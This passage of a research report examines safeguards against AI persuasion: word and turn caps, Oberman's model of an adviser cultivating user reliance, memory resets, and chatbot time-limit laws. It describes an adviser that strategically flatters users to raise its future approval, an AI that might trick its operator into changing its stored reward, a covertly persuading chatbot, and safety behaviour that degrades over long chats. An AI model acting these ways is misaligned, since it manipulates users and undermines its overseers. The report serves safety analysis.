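The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims didn't predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It seems more likely that a model producing a lot of evidence runs short of good evidence and adds false claims.

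### An AI that has to write like a person

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested a word limit directly. They first compared how well AI systems and people changed opinions on ten UK policy proposals. AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on research, and their pay rose with how much they persuaded.

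In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The researchers also added a capped AI, which had to write about as much as a debater and take as long. They assigned conversations at random and measured all effects against a non-political chat.

| | Ordinary AI | Capped AI | Coached debaters |
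|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds per reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Shift in opinion (points) | about 13.9 | about 9.7 | 9.7 |

The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points under the cap, which eliminated its advantage over the debaters. This is the best evidence that limiting length makes an AI less persuasive, but the researchers imposed short replies and long delays together. Either could be responsible, and a word cap alone might have less effect.

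The capped AI also made more claims per word. Multiplying words per reply by the number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words for an ordinary conversation and 350 for a capped one. The cap removed more than 80% of the words but only about two-thirds of the claims, because the AI went from one claim every 50 words or so to one every 30.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded, and it was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words. Again, nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The debaters also complicate this explanation, since after coaching they were as persuasive as the capped AI while making fewer than half as many claims. A cap that allowed only five claims might therefore still allow a lot of persuasion.

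Whether a cap protects people's judgment depends on why more claims persuade more, and Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons. Each claim may add a little evidence, in which case a cap mostly deprives people of evidence. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person is receptive to. A cap would then make that person less likely to see the argument, which is a loss if the argument is good but a protection if it exploits a weakness. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, in which case a cap would remove a misleading impression and little else. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

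The AI's effects didn't fade faster than the debaters' and canvassers' did. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that long, instant replies leave people too little time to think of objections, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner.

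People's ratings fit the idea that the cap mainly cuts information. They rated the capped AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments, and also about 12 points lower on how much they had learned. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. People also rated the capped AI 7.5 points higher on how human it seemed. If people are less wary of something that sounds human, the cap could lower their guard while reducing the information they get.

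People were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

Even setting the cap proved awkward. When the researchers asked models to keep to a certain length, some regularly wrote too much and others too little. So each day they changed the length they asked for:

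$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the average length they wanted, $p_t$ is the share of the data they had already collected, and $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average length so far. If they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, they asked for $(51 - 0.4 \times 60)/0.6 = 45$ words from then on. This works for an experiment because only the average matters. To protect a person from a long message, the software between the adviser and the person would have to enforce the limit.

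Other evidence on length is weaker. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the AI's messages were much longer than those of its human rivals, but they also used more complex sentences and expressed more conviction, and the study didn't vary these features separately. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length and found that longer texts were generally more persuasive, although very long ones sometimes did worse. However, the audience was other AI models, which may not respond to length as people do.

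Shorter replies might also protect people less when the adviser wants them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that conversations full of information were less effective at moving people to political action, and that changes in attitude and behaviour could be unrelated. For example, someone can come to believe that eating meat is wrong and keep eating it, or stop because a friend did, without learning any new facts.

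### How many turns it takes

There is much less evidence about turns. Both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and his colleagues let people stop anywhere between two and ten turns. Someone who stays for ten turns is probably more interested than someone who leaves after two, or finds the AI more convincing to begin with, so comparing their opinions afterwards wouldn't show what a limit does. The capped AI and the ordinary AI had equally long conversations, so extra turns don't explain the ordinary AI's larger effect, but this doesn't show what would happen if both had to stop after three turns.

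The voice assistant experiment is the closest thing to a randomised turn limit. Cutting the number of answers from six to four made little difference to people's preferences, while cutting it to one reduced the shift in preferences by a third on the vote measure and by more than half on the finer scale. But people picked their questions from a list, and the assistant couldn't build on anything they said. Later turns could matter more in a real conversation, where an adviser can use them to respond to objections.

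More turns might also help people resist persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the AI became less persuasive as the session went on, possibly because people got used to its style. Those who had resisted one deceptive attempt were also less likely to go along with the next. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, however, people facing emotional decisions became slightly more likely to switch to a harmful option in later scenarios, though this trend could be due to chance. If people learn to recognise an adviser's tricks over time, a very early cut-off would prevent that.

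### What the adviser knows about the person

The measured benefit of knowing what someone already believes is small, although in theory it helps an adviser a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their AI systems people's initial ratings and written explanations for them. In other versions, they also used nine further details, including age, gender, party and political knowledge, to train the AI or to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. They randomly chose who got a personalised conversation. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point.

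Instructions that relied on the person's own outlook didn't do well either. An AI told to draw out people's views before arguing was less persuasive than one given no particular strategy, and so was an AI told to frame its case in terms of their moral values.

Withholding personal data would therefore have reduced persuasion by less than half a point, while an average conversation moved people about nine points. But these experiments only tested what the AI knew at the start. Even without a profile, it exchanged about seven messages with each person and could learn from what they wrote. Age and party membership are also crude guides to what would persuade a particular person. Knowing that someone is afraid of losing their vegetarian friends is far more useful to an adviser than knowing their date of birth. That may be why tailoring to a psychological profile worked better in the other experiments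 that Akbulut and colleagues cite.

### What the caps would have bought

The next table compares the tighter and looser conditions in experiments by Epstein and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025, 2026). The point values for single messages are calculated from the reported percentage differences.

| Cap | Effect with the cap | Effect without it | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
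| One spoken answer instead of six | 43.8% more votes | 65.8% more votes | 67% |
| One 200-word message instead of a conversation (GPT-4o) | 7.2 points | 10.1 points | 71% |
| One 200-word message instead of a conversation (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | 66% |
| Short, slow replies instead of long, instant ones | 9.7 points | 13.9 points | 70% |

The experiments differ so much that the similar percentages may be a coincidence. But each of these fairly severe caps left about two-thirds of the effect in place, as most of the persuasion came from the first answer, the first 200 words or the first dozen claims. A cap would have to restrict even very short messages to remove the remaining effect, and the experiments on moral advice suggest that one sentence can be enough to persuade.

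A cap on words also removes true information. The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 experiments contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or roughly 15.5 true claims and 6.6 false ones. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or roughly 4.7 true claims and 0.9 false ones. Going from the first kind to the second removes 86% of the false claims and 70% of the true ones, which is almost two true claims lost for every false one avoided.

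These conversations differed in their models, training and instructions, and none had a word limit. A limit might not improve accuracy. Suppose that four in five of an adviser's claims about eating meat are accurate, regardless of how long its replies are. With the claim counts from the 2026 experiment, long replies would give the person about 30 true claims and 7 false ones, while short replies would give about 10 true and 2 false. The limit would remove five false claims but also 20 true ones, and the adviser would still choose which ten true claims to keep.

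Whether the person is better off depends on how the longer conversation would have affected their judgment, which a shift in opinion doesn't show. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tries to find a better measure by comparing how people's views change after two to ten messages to a chatbot with how views changed in deliberative polls, in which citizens discussed the same proposals. If a chatbot moves people's views the way a careful discussion would have, its influence is less worrying, and a cap on it would be harder to justify. Applying this test to views on eating meat would require first holding such a discussion and then trusting its result.

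## Limiting how long a person relies on one adviser

Most of the persuasion experiments ended after a single conversation. Someone who consults the same adviser for months may gradually stop checking what it says, even if every message is short and looks harmless.

Oberman (2026) models the process mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The paper's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn it recommends and can no longer work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

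### How reliance grows

Reliance, written $\varepsilon_t$, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the adviser in round $t$. In each round the adviser sends a message $m_t$. The chance that the person's situation then changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ is

$$\varepsilon_t\,F(x_{t+1}) + (1-\varepsilon_t)\,A(x_{t+1})$$

Here $F$ is the chance of that change if the person follows the message, and $A$ is the chance if they do what they would have done anyway. At $\varepsilon_t = 0.2$, someone who asks an adviser what to cook takes its suggestion one evening in five and otherwise cooks what they had planned.

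The adviser's messages also change reliance itself:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

A fraction $\delta$ of the reliance fades each round, while $\eta(m_t)$ measures how strongly the message increases it. If reliance is 20%, $\delta$ is 0.02 and $\eta$ is 0.1, reliance in the next round is $0.196 + 0.08 = 27.6\%$. Growth slows as reliance rises, because less behaviour remains independent. If every message has the same $\eta$, reliance settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, which is 83% with these numbers.

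A message can build reliance whatever it recommends. A flattering message that suggests the dinner a person had already planned still makes them a little more likely to follow the next message. A reviewer who checked each message separately for bad recommendations would find nothing wrong with it.

### When building reliance pays

Oberman then gives the adviser a choice between two kinds of message. It can answer, which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. Or it can cultivate, which means sending something flattering or engaging that is slightly less useful but builds reliance at rate $\eta$. The adviser's reward is the person's approval in each round:

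$$r = q(m) + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

The term $q(m)$ is approval for the message itself, which is lower by $c$ when the adviser cultivates. The term $\alpha\varepsilon$ reflects that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and so rate it higher. The adviser values a reward in the next round at $\gamma$ times the same reward now, so $\gamma$ measures its patience. At $\gamma = 0.95$, it effectively looks about 20 rounds ahead.

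Cultivating is therefore an investment. If reliance doesn't fade, one cultivating message to a person with no reliance raises approval by $\alpha\eta$ in every later round, which is worth $\alpha\eta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ today. The adviser gains if this exceeds the cost $c$. With fading included, that happens when $\gamma$ is above

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

In Oberman's main example, $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and nothing fades, so $\gamma^*$ is about 0.909. An adviser with $\gamma = 0.95$ is more patient than that, so it gains more from its first cultivating message (0.19) than it loses (0.1).

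Later cultivating messages bring in less, and the adviser stops once reliance reaches

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{c(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\eta\gamma}$$

This is about 47% in the example. If reliance starts at zero, the adviser cultivates for 64 rounds and then gives helpful answers for ever. An observer who began watching in round 65 would see only good behaviour, but by then the person follows the adviser almost half the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the adviser would keep cultivating until reliance reached about 90%.

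### How a reset changes the calculation

Suppose that reliance returns to zero after every $\tau$ rounds. A cultivating message in the first round then has only $\tau - 1$ rounds in which to pay for itself, and it does so only if $\tau$ is above

$$\tau^* = 1 + \frac{\ln \hat{\varepsilon}}{\ln \gamma}$$

In the example, this payback horizon is about 15.6 rounds. A cultivating message has a cost of 0.1. Sent at the start of a session, it brings in 0.097 if the session lasts 15 rounds and 0.102 if it lasts 16. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to cultivate in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

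The jump is smaller than it sounds. Working through the same equations for other session lengths gives:

| Rounds before a reset | Rounds spent cultivating | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 60 | 34 | 29% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

A limit that is somewhat too loose still prevents most of the reliance. The threshold itself is harder to find, because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real adviser. If cultivating messages built reliance ten times as fast ($\eta = 0.1$), the longest session without cultivation would be 2 rounds. If they reduced approval by half as much ($c = 0.05$), it would be 6 rounds. If they reduced approval by twice as much ($c = 0.2$), cultivation would never be worthwhile, however long the relationship lasted. The 15-round figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a guide to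 how long a real conversation should be.

### What each safeguard limits

Oberman compares the reset with two other safeguards, a check made once at launch and a standing cap on reliance.

The launch check confirms that reliance starts low and that no single message can shift the person's behaviour by more than their current reliance. Every message meets the second condition automatically, because someone who follows the adviser 5% of the time can't be moved by more than 5%, and the limit rises to 50% once they follow it 50% of the time. Oberman proves that no limit based only on reliance at launch can rule out an almost total loss of control, because a patient enough adviser will push reliance past any level short of 100%. The proof doesn't cover every test developers could run before launch. For example, testers could follow people through a hundred rounds and measure how quickly reliance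 grows, which this check doesn't measure.

A standing cap keeps reliance below some level $\bar\varepsilon$ throughout the relationship. Oberman measures the benefit by what the person can still secure for themselves whatever the adviser says. If each round is worth at most 1, the total at stake is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the cap limits the loss to

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, the total is 20 and the limit is $400\,\bar\varepsilon$. A 1% cap limits the loss to 4 out of 20, but a cap of 5% or more guarantees nothing. The guarantee is this weak because it accounts for advice that does lasting damage the first time someone follows it. When one round doesn't affect the next, as with choosing dinner, a 10% cap limits the loss to 10%.

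This measure of loss counts what the adviser could do as well as what it does. Suppose a person follows an adviser 30% of the time, and it always recommends what they would have chosen anyway. They lose nothing in practice, but they can be sure of only 70% of the value, since they would be slow to notice if the adviser changed. Counting this possible loss seems right for people whose adviser gets regular software updates.

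A cap on reliance is harder to enforce than a cap on words. Oberman requires only that the conversation can't loosen the cap on reliance. A person could cap their own reliance at 10% by planning nine out of ten dinners before opening the app. An institution could also set the cap, but Oberman points out that its staff use AI advisers too.

Caps and resets can't replace each other. A 10% cap leaves the adviser with a reason to cultivate reliance until it is close to 10%. Resetting often enough removes that reason, but it doesn't stop an adviser that cultivates reliance anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded flattery. Over 15 rounds, such an adviser could reach 13% reliance with $\eta = 0.01$ and 77% with $\eta = 0.1$. Reliance could rise higher if the person trusted the adviser from the start.

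Neither safeguard undoes what has already happened. Oberman gives an example of a bad situation that a person can enter but never leave. If a 5% cap holds and the adviser pushes towards that situation in every round, the person has a 92% chance of being in it after 50 rounds. A livestock farmer who asks an adviser whether to give up farming could face this risk, because the farmer only has to follow the advice to sell the herd once, and changing advisers afterwards won't reverse the sale.

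Both safeguards also have drawbacks. A cap on reliance blocks good advice as much as bad, and a reset erases what the adviser has learned about the person. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes people who used an emotional-support companion for 14 days. Their opening accounts of what was on their minds got about 3.4% shorter each day, while their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Memory of earlier sessions helped the companion tailor its support. After each reset, someone working through the arguments about meat would have to explain which ones they had already considered, and might well hear the same opening arguments again.

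### Whether wiping the adviser's memory resets the person

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but deleting the adviser's records may not break the person's habit of relying on it.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, come close to testing a limit on how long a person relies on one adviser. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group the chatbot started afresh every day, for another it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third it had a profile based on a questionnaire. Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice. Neither increase was faster with memory than without it.

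A daily memory wipe therefore did not stop people from becoming more receptive. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts, and those whose chatbot had no memory had become less comfortable asking other people. The daily changes were small, and because every participant used a chatbot, some of the increase may come from getting used to the study.

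Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found much the same over four weeks. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, including how engaging, likeable and helpful participants found it. Participants noticed the difference in memory, rating it at 84 out of 100 when the chatbot had this access, against 33 in the other group.

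A real reset would have to change the person's habits, for example through a long break or a period of deciding alone. Even then, reliance may fade slowly. If it fell by 2% a day, it would take about 34 days to halve.

Wiping the adviser's memory may not remove its motive to cultivate trust either. Suppose developers train it on ratings from people who come back week after week. Those whose trust it has built up will rate it higher even if it doesn't remember them, so training can still favour building that trust. To remove the motive, developers would have to reward the adviser only for the current session.

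### Sealed episodes

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, base a design on such a reward, which resembles the low-bandwidth oracle's episodic reward. Their AI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages, types replies and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The AI tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, which can no longer change by the time the operator can act on its messages in the outside world. It remembers earlier episodes and learns from them, so the design avoids one of the main drawbacks of a memory wipe.

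This design has a loophole, because the AI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It might then trick the operator into having that number changed after the operator leaves the room. To address this, Cohen and colleagues make the AI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that keeping track of the outside world takes extra memory, and prove that the AI will then probably lose any incentive to influence it. The proof covers only the long run, and building the AI would take far too much computation.

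The sealed room protects the outside world better than it protects the operator's judgment. During an episode, the AI is rewarded for being convincing, so it has to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover the deception and adjust the procedure. They suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument that the AI's proposal will fail. This would also help someone whose adviser has just told them that eating meat is wrong. In a new session, the adviser would earn approval by making a strong case against its own verdict and would gain nothing by defending its earlier answer, so the person would end up with a persuasive case on each side.

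In another variant, the AI's score depends on how accurately the operator predicts future events after reading its text. The AI could therefore score well by telling the operator what the next study of pain in fish is likely to find, but not by telling them whether eating fish is wrong.

### Whether cultivating costs the adviser anything

The payback horizon exists only because cultivating reduces approval at first. If $c$ were zero, $\gamma^*$ would be zero too, and cultivating would be worthwhile in any session with at least one round left.

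The experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that an adviser may often lose nothing by being warm, and may even gain from it. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. Over the month, they found the relationship-seeking versions no less helpful. An adviser rewarded for engagement would therefore gain from warmth immediately, even in a short session.

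Short sessions could even make matters worse. The warm versions' advantage in engagement over the cold ones shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. Developers who train an adviser on ratings of single conversations are measuring warmth when it is most appealing. Too much warmth put people off, however, and moderately warm versions did best.

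The results also cast some doubt on $\alpha$, the extra approval that comes with reliance. Over the month, people became sadder about parting from the chatbot. This effect was stronger with the relationship-seeking versions, although people found those versions less engaging. In 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell. An adviser that optimises ratings might therefore gain little from this kind of attachment. One that optimises return visits could gain more, since the relationship-seeking versions increased people's wish for AI companionship in the future by about 6 points.

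Kirk and colleagues' experiment also gives a rough idea of how fast warmth builds reliance, which they measured by whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. After weeks of conversations, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored only 2.7 points higher than those who talked to the cold ones. Topic had a larger effect, with people assigned to talk about their emotions and personal lives scoring 8.6 points higher than those assigned to discuss policy. That gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A conversation about eating meat could resemble either kind, depending on whether it stays with the arguments or turns to guilt and family dinners.

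*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier four-week trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for where each person had started. Longer use may have deepened dependence, but growing dependence could also have led to longer use, because the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and the topics and let participants choose how long to talk. There was also no group without a chatbot. The trial therefore can't show that a daily time limit would have made anyone less dependent.

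Fang and colleagues also measured something different from reliance in Oberman's sense, using a scale that covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. Someone can follow all of an adviser's recommendations without being attached to it, as the driver does, or be fond of an adviser and ignore its advice.

### Whether influence builds up over weeks

If reliance grows with use, an adviser's later messages should have more effect than its earlier ones. The best evidence on this comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. During the first four weeks, when the chatbot did not promote any view on universal basic income, average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against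 each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their support shifted no more.

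Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, at around 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have faded quickly. It was about three times the average among people whose conversations had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, though the researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect.

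These results count against the fear that a chatbot can gradually change someone's opinion without their noticing. Participants did notice something, since they rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But the experiment tests only part of Oberman's model, because the researchers told the chatbot to argue and did not tell it to make people dependent. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved more than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), as the model predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

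The comparison suggests that limiting a person to a few weeks with one adviser would have prevented very little in this case. The open conversation had a much larger effect, and it could have taken place on the first day. The person asking about meat has also raised the subject themselves, so the adviser doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up.

### What the model leaves out

In Oberman's model, the person either follows the message or does what they would have done without it. This leaves out a driver who hears an unexpected turn recommended, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Oberman shows that people who can use advice in this way can do at least as well as the person in the model, so the model's limits on loss still hold but may be too pessimistic. The omission is serious for the meat question, because the person wants to learn from the adviser's reasons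 and make up their own mind. The model can't describe someone who reads the adviser's argument about fish, finds a flaw and ends up with a better view than either of them had before.

The model also keeps the person's goals fixed, and Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work. The driver's destination stays the same, so one can say how much worse off the driver is. A person who starts out enjoying meat and ends up horrified by it would now judge the outcome by a different standard. Either good advice or manipulation could cause that change, and the model can't represent either.

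In the model, reliance depends on how strongly messages cultivate it, not on the quality of the advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites research on repeated legal decisions in which trust in an AI changed with its accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and the timing of its errors. If honest, accurate answers also build reliance, reliance will grow in long relationships even when the adviser isn't trying to cultivate it. Some of that growth is reasonable, since people should rely more on an adviser that keeps being right.

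Finally, people who stop doing something themselves may get worse at it. Someone who has let an adviser weigh moral arguments for a year, for example, could be out of practice when they switch it off. Oberman mentions this loss of skill but keeps it out of the model, noting that a reset wouldn't restore the skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that long-term studies mostly examine whether people trust an AI to the right degree, not whether they can still reason well without it.

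## Turn caps, time limits and break reminders in chatbots

Companies and governments have put limits on conversations with chatbots, though seldom to prevent manipulation. Microsoft set its limits to stop its model from behaving oddly, and lawmakers have mostly worried about children and about people who become dependent on an AI companion.

### Microsoft's five-turn limit

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a version of its search engine Bing that people could chat with. In a blog post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, the company reported that the chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions. Users could also provoke it into replies that didn't match the tone its designers intended.

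Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day. According to its data, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Microsoft cleared the chatbot's record of the old one so that the model "won't get confused".

Many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limits, first to six turns per session and 60 per day. The limits rose to 20 and 200 by the end of March and to 30 and 300 in June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). With the June change, Microsoft also let people continue conversations that had reached the old limit.

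Even the original cap let through more information than a low-bandwidth oracle would. At one bit per character, five replies of 1,000 characters carry about 5,000 bits, and the daily limit of 50 such replies allows about 50,000.

A long conversation can go wrong because the model changes or because the person does. Clearing the chat history resets the model, but the person still remembers what they have read. Microsoft seems to have treated these as separate problems. *The new Bing* (2023), its account of the product's safeguards, presents the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift". To keep people from relying too much on unsupported answers, the company instead added links to sources, told users they were talking to an AI and advised them to check the results.

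### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone who mentions suicide to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

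OpenAI's main remedy was to make its models more reliable in long conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them, so they should do better in ordinary ones. But OpenAI doesn't explain whether the figure counts replies or whole conversations. If it counts replies, and each has an independent 95% chance of being safe, a conversation with 20 replies has only a 36% chance of containing no failure.

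The accompanying comparison of models over long conversations used requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. Someone deciding whether to eat meat has more reason to worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A model could refuse dangerous requests for 200 messages while agreeing more and more with the user.

OpenAI's automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the previous version. For difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, the figures were 97% and 50%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found smaller improvements, with 39% fewer undesired answers on mental health and 42% fewer on reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. None of these scores separates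 long conversations from short ones, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to go along with a delusion at the hundredth message than at the tenth. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Keeping conversations short can also remove a safeguard. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI therefore has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

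In internal tests, this work improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%. OpenAI doesn't report the starting levels, so it is unclear how many unsafe answers remained. But the results suggest that short sessions without memory have a drawback. Erasing a chatbot's memory after five turns keeps it from drifting far, but it also means that signs of despair in a person's second question can't inform the answer to the sixth.

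### ChatGPT's reminders and Character.AI's time limit

ChatGPT began reminding people to take breaks in August 2025. During a long session, an easily dismissed pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions stopping. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI didn't specify how long a session has to last before the pop-up appears, and said it would keep adjusting the timing.

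The same announcement describes a change that matters more for people's judgment. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh pros and cons without giving an answer. A low-bandwidth oracle does the opposite, giving a verdict without reasons. If ChatGPT handled the meat question this way, the person would get considerations but no recommendation, which would block the kind of one-sentence advice that swayed people in the experiments on moral dilemmas. But an adviser with an agenda would have plenty of room to slant the pros and cons.

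OpenAI writes that it doesn't measure success by time spent, but pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. People may also return because they have come to depend on it. A break reminder doesn't help distinguish the two reasons, because a dependent user who takes the break and returns the next morning looks the same as a satisfied one.

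Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, imposed a much stricter limit. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. In October 2025 it announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, reduce that time gradually and end open-ended chat for them by 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company planned to let teenagers keep making videos, stories and streams with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban on open-ended chat took effect that day.

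Character.AI first limited users' time and later restricted the kind of interaction they could have. The later restriction is harder to get around by logging in again, but it still depends on knowing who is under 18, so the company introduced age checks at the same time.

### What the law requires

Most of the laws apply to companion chatbots. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant that remembers its users might count as a companion, depending on how courts read the definition.

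These are the main rules on reminders and time limits, including one that is about to take effect:

| Law | Whom it protects | What the chatbot's operator must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | All users of AI companions | State that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
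| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | Remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | 1 January 2026 |
| China, interim measures on human-like AI services | All users of services offering continuing emotional interaction | Remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, and offer time limits in a mode for minors | 15 July 2026 |
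| Washington, HB 2225 | Users of companion chatbots | Remind them every three hours in long conversations that they are talking to an AI | 1 January 2027 |

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 243 required the three-hour break reminders for all users. It also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The second requirement came close to addressing the cultivation of reliance that Oberman models. The final law omits it and limits the break reminders to minors.

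New York's law, which the New York State Senate published as *Notifications* (2025), only requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. The notice doesn't have to mention a break, but the governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting, lists this requirement under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

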